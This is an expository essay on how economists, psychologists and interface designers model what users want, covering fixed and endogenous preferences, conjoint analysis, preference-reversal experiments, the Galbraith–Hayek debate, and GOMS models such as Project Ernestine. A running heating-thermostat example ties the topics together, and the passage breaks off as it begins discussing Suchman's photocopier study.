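# How technology designers model human goals, and whether those goals change in response to technology

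## What it means to model a person's goals

A model of a user's goals is a designer's account of what people want from a product and why they want it. It may be a number in a specification, an estimate from past behaviour, or a theory of how people come to want things. Economists, engineers, psychologists and sociologists build such models differently, and they disagree most deeply about whether goals are settled before a product arrives or change along with the things people use.

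A heating controller illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a household keeps its living room at 21°C. One designer assumes the household wants 21°C and builds a controller that holds that temperature. Official energy calculations make a similar assumption. The UK government's *HEM-TP-04 Space heating and cooling demand*, a technical paper for its Home Energy Model, defines heating demand as the heat that a space needs "in order to achieve a desired temperature", and takes that temperature as given. The older Standard Assessment Procedure, which rates the energy performance of British homes, also specifies the desired temperatures. BRE, a British building-research organisation, lists these as 21°C in the living area and 18°C elsewhere, with a weekday heating pattern of two hours on, seven off, seven on and eight off.

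Google designed its Nest thermostats to infer the temperature people want from how they turn the dial. According to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, the software at first builds every adjustment into a schedule, and later responds only to changes that recur on more than one day. It chooses only temperatures that a person has set at least once. The fourth-generation model can apply its changes automatically or suggest them to the household, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*.

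People who grew up with central heating may want 21°C because central heating made it ordinary, a possibility that research on thermal comfort examines. If so, earlier heating systems partly shaped the preference the designer is modeling, and the next controller could change it again.

### Ends, preferences, values and norms

The figure of 21°C can stand for several different things, and four terms help to keep them apart.

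A goal, or end, is what a person ultimately wants from using something, as opposed to the means of getting it. For example, people usually heat a room to 21°C as a means to some other goal, such as comfort, a baby's sleep, dry laundry or a piano that stays in tune.

A preference ranks one option over another, and it need not come with a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as comparative evaluations that are subjective, meaning that they belong to a person or group. Preferring 21°C to 18°C at seven in the morning is one example. Economists commonly attach preferences to bundles of goods, which hides what the person wants the goods for. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she intends to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Temperature preferences also depend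 on purpose, since a person who prefers 21°C for reading may prefer 17°C for sleeping.

A value is a personal or shared standard for judging things good or bad. In *Understanding value change*, the philosopher van de Poel (2022) distinguishes two views of values. Many psychologists regard them as fairly stable parts of a personality that guide choices across many situations. Other scholars regard them as social facts, which individuals may reject but cannot simply ignore, because other people expect them to respect those values. Thrift is a value on either view. It applies to setting the thermostat as well as to buying food, clothes and holidays, and it can conflict with a preference. For example, someone may prefer to heat their home to 21°C and still think it wasteful.

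The official British heating figure is partly an estimate of how people heat their homes and partly a judgement about how warm a home ought to be, which makes it closer to a value than to a preference. BRE defends it as a reasonable or adequate standard of heating that is unlikely to cause health problems, and accepts that it may be somewhat better than the true average.

A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from mere regularities with the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which most people do whether or not they expect others to do it. Everyone on a street turning the heating on at six may be a mere regularity too. Hosts are following a norm if they warm the living room because they believe that other hosts do so and that guests think they should.

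Norms can differ completely from preferences. Van de Poel takes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri the idea of pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone privately dislikes a norm but follows it because they believe the others approve of it. Every host on a street might prefer 18°C and a jumper but still heat to 21°C for visitors, and a controller that infers wishes from the dial would record a preference for 21°C. A norm can also influence people without making them conform to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the prey. Similarly, a family that cannot afford to warm the house for guests might invite no one in winter, and its thermostat readings would not show that it was avoiding a norm.

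### Changes of means and changes of ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* defines technology as, in part, all the fabricated means that people use for practical ends. A new product therefore changes the available means almost by definition. It is harder to establish whether it also changes people's ends, because a change of means can look like a change of ends. For example, someone who stops writing letters may still want to keep in touch but find the telephone quicker.

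The confusion arises because an action reflects beliefs as well as wants. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Bowles (1998) explains that he takes aspirin because he dislikes pain, believes that aspirin relieves it, and believes that the little white object is an aspirin. If he lost either belief, he would stop taking the tablet, even though he would still dislike pain.

A model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on preferences, makes the separation exact. Let *w* stand for a complete way things might turn out, *u*(*w*) for how good the person considers it, and *P*(*w* | *X*) for how probable the person thinks it if option *X* comes about. The desirability of *X* is then the probability-weighted average

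*U*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *X*) × *u*(*w*),

and the person prefers *X* to *Y* when *U*(*X*) is greater than *U*(*Y*). A new belief alters *P* and leaves *u* alone, yet it can still reverse the ranking. Philosophers call this a doxastic change of preference, from the Greek word for belief. A valuational change is a change in the evaluations themselves, and it is the kind that can amount to a change of ends.

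In an invented example, some parents value a good night's sleep for their baby at 10 and a bad night at 0. They think the probability of a good night is 0.9 at 21°C and 0.4 at 18°C, and they subtract 3 for the extra heating. The warmer room scores 9 − 3 = 6 and the cooler room 4, so they choose 21°C. Then a nurse persuades them that babies sleep just as well in a cooler room. The cooler room now scores 9 and the warmer room still scores 6, so they turn the heating down to 18°C. Their neighbours start with the same values and beliefs and hear nothing from the nurse, but they come to object to burning gas in itself and subtract 6 for the extra heating instead of 3. The warmer room now scores 3 for them and the cooler room 4, so they turn the heating down too.

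Both thermostats have recorded the same move from 21°C to 18°C, but the parents changed a belief about how to reach their goal, while the neighbours acquired a new goal. More data from the same two living rooms might never reveal this difference, but a different situation would. If solar panels gave both houses free heat, the extra cost would disappear, so the neighbours would go back to 21°C (9 against 4), and the parents would have no reason to (9 against 9).

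Modeling goals also requires choosing how generally to describe them, and more data cannot settle that choice. A goal may itself be a means to another goal, as when people keep in touch to avoid loneliness or heat a room to be comfortable. An analyst who describes the goal generally enough can present almost any change as a change of means, saying that people have always wanted comfort and only their way of getting it has changed. That is often true, but a goal as general as comfort gives a designer very little to build from. If the analyst instead describes goals very finely, every new gadget creates one. A claim that technology has or has not changed what people want therefore needs to specify how generally it describes the want. A goal can also change while its description stays the same. If years of instant messages lead friends to feel neglected after a day's silence, "keeping in touch"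 demands more than it did when friends wrote letters.

### Three questions for any model of goals

Three questions apply to every approach: what does the model represent, where does the information come from, and may the thing represented move?

Most heating controllers represent a temperature for each hour of the week. These temperatures are far removed from what the household ultimately wants, which limits what the product can do. If the household wants a baby to sleep well, a thicker blanket might work better than raising the temperature by two degrees, but software that represents only temperatures cannot identify that option. A richer model could include the household's ultimate goals, its values, or the norms its members feel bound by, but it would need information that a dial cannot supply.

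That information may come from the designer's own assumptions, an official standard, what people say, what they do, or research into how a practice arose. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference. The inference can be wrong. A person who turns the thermostat to 25°C, believing the room will warm up faster, may want 21°C soon and not want 25°C at all. In a family of three, a schedule built from everyone's adjustments may not match any one person's preferences. Google's newer thermostat can also add energy-saving temperatures to the schedule based on a phone's location or a motion sensor, so part of the schedule may reflect the company's judgement about what suits an empty house rather than the family's adjustments.

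A model can allow a person's goals to change without treating the product as one of the causes. Nest thermostats work this way. If someone starts getting up half an hour earlier and adjusts the heating each day, the schedule changes to match, and a household whose routine has changed a great deal can erase the "learned temperature preferences" and begin again. In both cases the change starts in the household's life. Neither procedure estimates how far months of living with the thermostat's own schedule have altered what the household finds comfortable.

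### Fixed and endogenous preferences

The fixed-preference assumption is that what people want does not depend on the product being designed. A designer who makes this assumption can still accept that tastes change for other reasons, such as age, illness or having a child. Economists call preferences exogenous when they come from outside the system under study.

An endogenous preference is one that is partly produced by the system that satisfies it. If a heating system accustoms people to 21°C and then supplies 21°C, their preference for it is endogenous to that system. Bowles, who studies how markets and other economic institutions affect what people want, uses "preference" more widely than the definition above, to include values, habits and addictions, but his test for a changed preference also applies to products. New incentives and constraints can alter behaviour without changing preferences,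 whereas a changed preference also explains what people do in situations other than the one that produced it. A household that turns its heating down to 18°C when gas prices double, and returns to 21°C when they fall, has responded to a constraint. If it stays at 18°C after prices fall, and opens the windows in overheated hotel rooms, its preference has probably changed.

*What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes science and technology studies as a field that joins research on science and technology as social institutions to research on their effects and control. One of the field's central ideas is co-production, the thesis that technology and social order, including values, shape each other. Jasanoff (2004) argues in *States of Knowledge* that how people know and represent the world is inseparable from how they choose to live in it, and that this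 applies even more strongly to technology.

Co-production is a broader and looser claim than preference endogeneity. A preference is endogenous when a system influences how someone ranks options, and researchers can in principle measure that influence. In co-production, influence runs in both directions at once. Central heating may shape people's idea of how a decent room feels, while ideas of a decent home lead builders to install central heating. Co-production also covers institutions, identities and shared standards. Jasanoff presents it as an idiom, a way of interpreting complex events, and claims neither lawlike consistency nor predictive power for it. It gives designers a reason to look for changes in what people value, but no estimate of how large those changes are.

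### What the choice of model decides

A controller could cool a living room from 21°C to 19°C over twenty weeks, a tenth of a degree each week, without anyone touching the dial. A designer who took 21°C as the household's goal would measure the gap between that target and the room temperature, and find the controller two degrees off. A designer who relied on the dial would count corrections, find none, and rate the controller as highly as one that had stayed at 21°C. If the household later chose 19°C itself, that choice would seem to confirm the second designer's rating.

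Someone who treats the preference as endogenous has to consider that the controller may have helped produce the preference that now counts in its favour. A record of adjustments isn't enough to measure this effect. Researchers would also have to ask people what they found comfortable before the cooling began, or compare them with similar households whose rooms stayed at 21°C. Treating preferences as endogenous also raises the question of permission, which hardly comes up if preferences are fixed. The temperatures would be identical whether the household had asked for help getting used to a cooler house or the manufacturer had decided on the change without telling anyone.

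Bowles argues that anyone who ignores such effects can neither accurately predict the consequences of a new policy or institution nor coherently evaluate them. An engineer who assumes that a family will keep wanting 18°C, for example, will overestimate the savings from insulation if the warmer house leads the family to want 21°C. Evaluation is even harder, because the slow cooling made the household worse off by its original ranking but suits it well by its final one. Designers who start from values face the same problem. According to van de Poel, the possibility that values change after a technology is designed has major implications for value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout design, since a product can meet the standards of the people it was made for but fall short of the ones they hold a few years later.

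## Goals as fixed preferences

Economists have the most developed formal model of what people want, and in its standard form, preferences are fixed. Designers rely on this assumption when they estimate demand for something that does not yet exist.

### Rankings, utility and revealed preference

The model starts from a consistent ranking of options. The ranking must be complete, so that a person facing any two options prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For any finite list ranked in this way, an economist can write down a utility function *u*, which gives each option a number such that

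*u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when the person likes *x* at least as much as *y*.

The numbers show only the order of preferences. If a household prefers 21°C to 19°C and 19°C to 17°C, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe its preferences as well as 100, 5 and 0. Order alone is not enough to describe preferences among gambles. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few further conditions, utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count this among the results that encourage researchers to describe people as maximising a single number.

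Nobody can observe how a person ranks options, so economists usually rely on revealed preferences, which they infer from purchases and other choices. A click on a website can also serve as such a choice. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no access to anyone's thoughts. However, this year's purchases are a guide to what a person will want next year only if the person's ranking has not changed.

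### Conjoint analysis and the logit model

Market researchers use a survey technique called conjoint analysis to apply this model to products that are still being designed. They break a product down into attributes, such as price and features, and combine these into hypothetical versions. Respondents see a few versions at a time and pick the one they would buy, usually over several rounds. Because the attributes appear in different combinations, a statistician can estimate how much each one contributes to people's choices. These contributions, called part-worths, add up to a score *V* for any version, including versions that no respondent saw.

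People do not always pick the option with the highest score, so researchers need a rule for turning scores into probabilities. The logit model is a common choice:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*V*ⱼ),

where *P*(*i*) is the probability of choosing option *i*, and the sum covers every option on offer. One way to derive it supposes that each person's utility for an option is *V* plus a random amount, which stands for everything the researcher failed to measure, and that each person takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the resulting shares. AI researchers know the same rule as Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write it with a multiplier β in front of the scores. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always taking the best option.

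Suppose a manufacturer is considering three versions of a heating controller. In its survey (all figures here are invented), phone control has a part-worth of 1.2, a self-learning schedule has a part-worth of 0.8, and each extra pound on the price subtracts 0.01.

| Version | Price | Score *V* | exp(*V*) | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dial | £50 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.61 | 21.4% |
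| Dial with phone control | £100 | 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 | 1.22 | 43.2% |
| Dial with phone control and learned schedule | £200 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0.0 | 1.00 | 35.4% |

If the manufacturer makes only the version that most people would choose, it builds the one with phone control. But the learning version could be more profitable. If the learning version earns £50 a sale and the phone version £30, a hundred buyers offered all three versions would bring in £1,770 from the learning version and £1,296 from the phone version.

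The formula is known to handle near-duplicates poorly. If the manufacturer adds a second phone version that differs only in colour, the formula predicts that the two phone versions' combined share will rise to 60% of sales, taking buyers from the plain dial and the learning version in equal proportion. In practice, the new colour would mostly take buyers from the old one. Researchers have more elaborate models that correct for this, but with most of them they still estimate one set of part-worths and treat it as a fact about the customers.

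### Stigler and Becker on learning to love music

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) argues that economists can treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, even though people come to like things they once did not. Its main example comes from the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become.

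Their argument begins by relocating what people want. On their account, a household does not value records or concert tickets as such. It combines the goods it buys with its own time and skill to produce the things it does value, which they call commodities, and music appreciation is one of these. Utility depends only on commodities:

*U* = *U*(*M*, *Z*),

where *M* is music appreciation and *Z* is everything else. The central premise is that this function stays the same throughout a person's life.

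They then suppose that appreciation depends on the hours a person spends on music and on a stock of relevant skill and knowledge, which they call consumption capital. An hour of listening yields more to someone with more of this capital, and listening adds to the stock. The effective price of a unit of appreciation, its shadow price, is therefore

π = *w* / *m* − *A*,

where *w* is the value of an hour, *m* is the extra appreciation that another hour yields, and *A* is the value of the time that today's practice will save later. As skill grows, *m* rises and appreciation becomes cheaper. (*A* shrinks as a person ages and has fewer years left to benefit, which pushes the price the other way, but Stigler and Becker assume that the effect of skill wins.) Since people take more of what becomes cheaper, the listener's growing devotion follows without any change in *U*.

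In an invented example that ignores *A*, an hour of listening is valued at £12. A beginner gets two units of appreciation from an hour, so each unit costs her £6. Ten years later she gets six units from an hour, and each costs £2. If she now wants 36 units a week where she used to want 8, her listening rises from four hours to six. If she wants only 18, it falls to three hours, although she gets more than twice as much appreciation as before. An observer who counts hours would report that she had grown fonder of music in the first case and tired of it in the second, but in this model her tastes have not changed in either case.

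Stigler and Becker treat heroin as a means of producing euphoria, and suppose that each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so that the next unit of euphoria costs more. If users' demand for euphoria is insensitive to its price, they take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. On this account, a user who correctly foresaw all this would be better off than if someone had prevented him from using the drug. Because the account holds tastes constant, an addiction can be costly, but the drug cannot have changed what the addict wants.

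### Whether evidence could refute stable tastes

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, so they ask readers to judge it by its results. They even call it trivial in one sense, since it only tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. In their view, an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has stopped trying to explain it, when looking further for hidden prices and incomes might find an explanation.

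That makes the general thesis very hard to refute, so it works better as a rule for doing research than as a finding about people. Nobody can measure music capital directly, and a researcher who infers it from someone's increased listening, then uses it to explain that increase, is reasoning in a circle. More specific versions of the thesis are easier to test. Stigler and Becker expect devotion to music to grow faster among the young, who have more years to benefit from their skill. They also propose distinguishing beneficial addictions from harmful ones by how strongly demand responds to price, which economists can estimate separately. A psychologist could test listeners' ability to follow a fugue. If their listening doubled while every such measure of skill stayed flat, that would be evidence against this account of their devotion. It wouldn't refute the general thesis, because an economist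 could always propose another skill that nobody had measured.

Even if Stigler and Becker are right, their argument gives little support to the manufacturer's survey. They hold constant the desire for things like music appreciation, prestige and euphoria. Demand for the products that supply these things changes with skill, knowledge and habit, and a conjoint survey measures demand for products. Their argument therefore implies that a part-worth of 0.8 for a learned schedule could change a great deal after a year of living with one.

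### Experiments on constructed preferences

More basically, people may not have a ranking for the survey to find. Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when someone requests it, so the answer depends on how the question is asked.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic used pairs of bets to test whether people have a single ranking of their options. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone with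 a single ranking should ask more for the bet they prefer. Yet 127 of the students, or 73%, put the higher price on the riskier bet in every case where they had chosen the safer one.

In 42.5% of responses, people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher. Only 3.1% showed the opposite combination. Careless answers should produce reversals in both directions, so carelessness does not explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount to be won and adjusting it downwards too little, which inflates the price of a bet with a big prize. In their view, people choosing between two bets have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds.

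The students in that experiment did not play for real money. In another, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, saw every bet three times and heard their earlier answers read back. Six always reversed their preferences and five sometimes did. The experimenter then tried to talk those 11 out of it, if necessary by describing a "money pump". He could sell a student the riskier bet at the student's own high price, swap it for the safer bet, which the student preferred, buy that back at the student's lower price, and start again, making a profit each time. Six students changed their answers after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the pump. Two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that gamblers in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences.

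The prices people will pay are even easier to influence than this suggests. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products worth about $70 each on average. They asked the students to write the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price, to say whether they would buy each product at that price, and then to name the most they would pay. A random draw decided which answer would determine a real sale. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The title refers to this combination of sensible rankings and arbitrary prices.

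An arbitrary level can determine what a company builds. Suppose respondents in the invented controller survey had first seen an advertisement for a £400 model, and that this halved their sensitivity to price, from −0.01 a pound to −0.005. The scores would become −0.25, 0.7 and 1.0, and the manufacturer would build the learning version, although nobody had changed their mind about the features. The real experiment involved one class of 55 students, so its threefold difference is a poor guide to how far prices would move in a shop, but a social security number should have had no effect at all.

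### The reply that experience uncovers preferences

Economists can reply with Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people answer erratically when a task is unfamiliar and little depends on it, but with practice and real incentives they find out what they wanted all along. On this view, laboratory experiments test people before they have had enough practice, while a shopper who has bought wine for twenty years knows what a bottle is worth to her.

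Ariely and colleagues tested part of this with an unpleasant noise, which participants could sample and which has no market price. They played a 30-second scream to 132 people, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept in each of nine further trials, in which the payments and screams were real. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, but their prices did not converge over the nine trials.

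An auction did no better. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid the payment they would accept to hear the noise, and the three lowest bidders in each round heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Half the groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and the other half 50 cents. The 10-cent groups received an average of 8 cents a sound, against 59 cents for the rest. Bids within most groups converged over the rounds, but different groups settled on different prices, so the convergence doesn't show that people were discovering a true price. A fair test of the hypothesis has to give people different starting points and check whether they reach the same result.

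Some evidence does favour stable underlying preferences. In a version with 90 students and sounds ten times as long, people with higher social security numbers again demanded more money, $5.76 against $3.55, but they ranked the noise no differently among annoyances such as missing a bus or giving blood. Perhaps the students knew how much they disliked the noise but not what that was worth in dollars. But a later experiment found the same arbitrariness without any money, when people traded minutes of noise against a drink of Gatorade and vinegar. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad even after they have tried it.

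None of these experiments lasted more than an afternoon, so they don't show what twenty years of buying wine might do. They do show that a little practice and a little money are not enough. Designers can probably rely more safely on how people rank similar products than on how much they say they would pay.

### Galbraith, Hayek and the origin of wants

If people do not start with settled preferences, producers may help to create them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, passively when people see what their neighbours have, and actively through advertising and salesmanship. The urgency of those wants therefore could not justify higher production, as economists had claimed. Because wants rise with production, he concluded, economists can no longer assume that people are better off when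 more is produced.

The economist Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn to want advertised goods, but wrote that they learn to want nearly everything apart from food, shelter and sex, by seeing others enjoy it. He argued that an acquired want can still be important. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and teachers work hard to instil a taste for literature in children who would not otherwise have one. If Galbraith's argument showed that the want for detergent was unimportant, it would show the same about the want for literature.

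Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to, he argued, but its rivals try to influence the same people in other directions, and the example of other consumers influences them more than any one producer does. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some force if a producer could decide what its customers would want. Whether a producer can do this is a question of fact, and the answer could differ between a soap maker with fifty competitors and a company that supplies most of what a person sees in a day.

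Stigler and Becker went further than Hayek and denied that advertising changes tastes at all. In their model, an advertisement changes what people believe a product will do for them. If it convinces a buyer that a coat confers more prestige, she believes she gets more prestige for the same money, so the effective price of prestige has fallen for her. They allow that the belief may be false. The model keeps tastes stable but does little to rebut Galbraith, since a company that sells coats by giving buyers false beliefs still creates demand for coats.

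The evidence on advertising tends to support Hayek. Bowles cites research by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, who found that personal contact was considerably more effective than advertising at getting people to switch brands of food, soap and other everyday goods. He compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people pick up from friends and rivals, mostly without meaning to. The weaker effect of advertising does not support the assumption that preferences are fixed, because other people still influence them.

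Some of Bowles's best evidence concerns jobs. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in bringing up their children. Independent-minded men may seek out independent work, but Kohn's statistical analysis found influence in both directions. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. When workers' jobs became more passive or more active, so did their leisure and their involvement in politics. The result held in eight of the nine groups he examined. Bowles grants that little of the evidence he collects would convince a determined sceptic, and a follower of Stigler and Becker could say that active jobs teach skills that make active leisure easier.

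Bowles considers the assumption of fixed preferences unrealistic, but he also sees why economists keep it. It gives them a common framework, stops them from inventing a new taste whenever a prediction fails, and reflects a sensible dislike of governments that try to engineer people's minds. Many economists have since dropped the assumption, at least in their models. Bisin and Verdier (2023) describe two decades of intensive work on how preferences form.

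### What the assumption does to a product

Designers who treat preferences as fixed can judge a product by whether people choose it over the alternatives. This standard is clear, and it is democratic in the sense that it does not let designers overrule customers whose tastes they find vulgar. However, it gives designers no way to judge how a product affects those tastes.

Suppose the manufacturer builds the learning controller after all, and a year later repeats its survey among people who have lived with one. The part-worth of a learned schedule has risen from 0.8 to 1.5. This raises the learning version's score from 0.0 to 0.7 and its predicted share from 35% to 52%, so it now beats the phone version comfortably. Perhaps these households have discovered that they never enjoyed fiddling with the heating. Or perhaps they have forgotten how to run it themselves, and would regret that if they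 noticed. The manufacturer gets 1.5 in both cases and concludes that it has a better product. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about using preferences to guide AI and institutions. They argue that a ranking records what people choose but not why, so it cannot be used to distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change.

A change that raises or lowers every score by the same amount would not show up in the survey, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the logit formula equally and leaves the shares unchanged. If a year with the controller had made people fussier about temperature, and so a little less content with every heating system they could buy, all three scores might fall by 0.5. The predicted shares would still be 21.4%, 43.2% and 35.4%.

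## Goals as tasks known in advance

The manufacturer of the hypothetical heating controller could use a survey to choose which version to build, but not to decide how to arrange its buttons. For decisions about layout, early researchers in human-computer interaction needed a model of a person using the product. They took one from the psychology of problem solving, in which a person starts with a goal, divides it into subgoals and works through the steps for each. Anyone building such a model has to know the goal in advance.

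### GOMS and the time it takes to move a phrase

*GOMS Model Manuscript Editing*, a chapter of Card, Moran and Newell's 1983 book *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, describes the user of a text editor with four components, whose initials spell GOMS. Goals are what the user has to accomplish. Operators are the available actions, such as pointing, pressing a key or checking the screen. A method is a sequence of operators and subgoals that achieves a goal, and selection rules determine which method the user picks when several would work. In their standard example, the user has a printed manuscript marked with corrections and must make the same changes in the electronic copy.

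John and Kieras (1994), in *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques*, estimate how long it takes to correct a text by moving a phrase with a mouse and menus, using step times from earlier experiments.

| Subgoal | Steps, in seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the phrase | prepare mentally 1.35, point to its start 1.10, click 0.20, point to its end 1.10, shift-click 0.48 | 4.23 |
| Cut it | prepare 1.35, point to the Edit menu 1.10, press 0.10, point to Cut 1.10, release 0.10 | 3.75 |
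| Choose the new place | prepare 1.35, point 1.10, click 0.20 | 2.65 |
| Paste it | prepare 1.35, point to the Edit menu 1.10, press 0.10, point to Paste 1.10, release 0.10 | 3.75 |
| Whole task | | 14.38 |

A designer can use these figures to judge a feature before anyone builds it. For example, if the user could keep one hand on the keyboard and replace each menu command with two keystrokes of 0.28 seconds each, cutting and pasting would each take 1.91 seconds, and the whole task would take 10.70 seconds. John and Kieras want models like this to be about 80% accurate, with less than a fifth of the effort of building and testing a prototype.

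The same arithmetic applies to selection rules. A user can delete a phrase by highlighting it and pressing the delete key once, or by clicking at its end and pressing the key once for each character. John and Kieras give the example of a user who highlights anything longer than eight characters. If the mental preparation is the same for both methods, highlighting takes 3.16 seconds and deleting character by character takes 1.30 + 0.28*n* seconds for *n* characters. Highlighting is therefore faster for seven or more characters, so this user's rule is close to the fastest one.

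NGOMSL, a version of GOMS, also predicts how long a procedure takes to learn. John and Kieras allow 17 seconds for each line of the procedure and 7 seconds for each item to memorise, such as the name of a menu. They estimate that someone who knew none of the methods for moving text would need 801 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to learn them.

"Goal" has a narrow meaning here. John and Kieras explain that a goal differs from an operator only in the level of detail. The analyst breaks goals down further but leaves operators whole. In principle, an analyst could continue down to the twitches of single muscles. But the method does not work back from moving a phrase to the reason for moving it. In the manuscript example, somebody has already decided what the text should say. Analysts must get their list of top-level goals from interviews, observation or, at worst, their own intuition, and John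 and Kieras warn that the later analysis will not find a goal they missed or correct one they got wrong.

The models also describe idealised performance. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues raised this objection to such studies, noting that Card and colleagues ignored errors and gave their subjects practice and instruction beforehand.

### Project Ernestine

Some workplaces do meet the conditions that GOMS requires. In the late 1980s, the American telephone company NYNEX was considering new workstations for its toll and assistance operators, who answered when callers dialled 0. They handled hundreds of calls a day, often for years, and rarely made mistakes. The company estimated that shortening the average call by one second would save it $3 million a year.

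In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) used a version of GOMS to predict how fast the operators would work. They videotaped experienced operators handling staged calls on the existing workstation, chose one call for each of 15 types, and divided it into operations as short as a twentieth of a second. They charted which operations had to wait for which others, because an operator listens, reads and types at the same time. The longest chain of dependent operations, called the critical path, determines how long the call lasts. They then built charts of the same 15 calls on the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it.

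Meanwhile, NYNEX ran a separate four-month field trial comparing 24 operators who took real calls on the new workstation with 24 others of similar speed who kept the old one. The main analysis covered 72,390 calls.

Gray and colleagues predicted from the charts that the new workstation would add 0.63 seconds to the average call. In the trial it added 0.65 seconds, excluding the first month, when operators were still learning. The added time would have cost NYNEX almost $2 million a year. A simpler calculation had given a saving of 4.1 seconds per call, or $12.2 million a year. It subtracted the time for each keystroke the new design eliminated and the time gained from its faster screen. Estimates of this kind had persuaded NYNEX to pay for the trial.

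The simple calculation failed because it included savings that did not shorten the call. The new workstation filled the whole screen 0.88 seconds sooner but displayed the first line 0.57 seconds later, and operators needed only that line to choose a greeting. In one type of calling-card call, the new procedure required one fewer keystroke overall but made the call longer. It removed two keystrokes from the beginning, when the operator had time to spare while talking to the customer, and added one at the end, when the operator had to finish typing before releasing the call.

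The agreement between 0.63 and 0.65 makes the models look more precise than they were. They underestimated the length of calls by about 4% on both workstations. From the percentages Gray and colleagues report, that is roughly 0.8 seconds a call, more than the difference between the workstations. The errors cancelled because they were almost the same for both. The predicted length was more than 20% off for eight of the 15 types of call, although the models got the direction of the difference right for 12. Even so, their prediction was right on the company's question, where a reasonable estimate was wrong.

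That question was about speed. In the models, the operators' goals were to establish who should pay, at what rate, and when the connection was complete. These were the telephone company's goals, and it trained its operators to pursue them. A caller might also want reassurance, and an operator might want a job with some conversation in it. In one staged call, the customer gave far more information than necessary and the operator politely waited for her to finish. The call lasted almost twice as long as such calls usually did, and a model of this kind can represent the operator's courtesy only as extra time.

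Task models can still lead designers to question a task. The charts showed that conversation and the computer's response time determined the length of most calls, while typing rarely did. In an earlier paper on the project, *GOMS Meets the Phone Company*, Gray, John and colleagues concluded that if they had done the analysis at the start, the company would have redesigned the task rather than the workstation. But they would presumably have judged a redesigned task by its speed too. To decide whether a faster call is a better one, the analyst needs a standard from outside the model.

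### Suchman's photocopier

Unlike the operators in Project Ernestine, who knew their work thoroughly, the people the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center were using a machine for the first time. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) calls the resulting book a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of cognitive science.

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) recounts that customers had complained that a large Xerox photocopier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. She watched people use it in offices for about 20 hours and found them visibly confused, and she was just as confused herself. She then videotaped newcomers using the copier with an expert help system, a computer program that displayed instructions on a screen.

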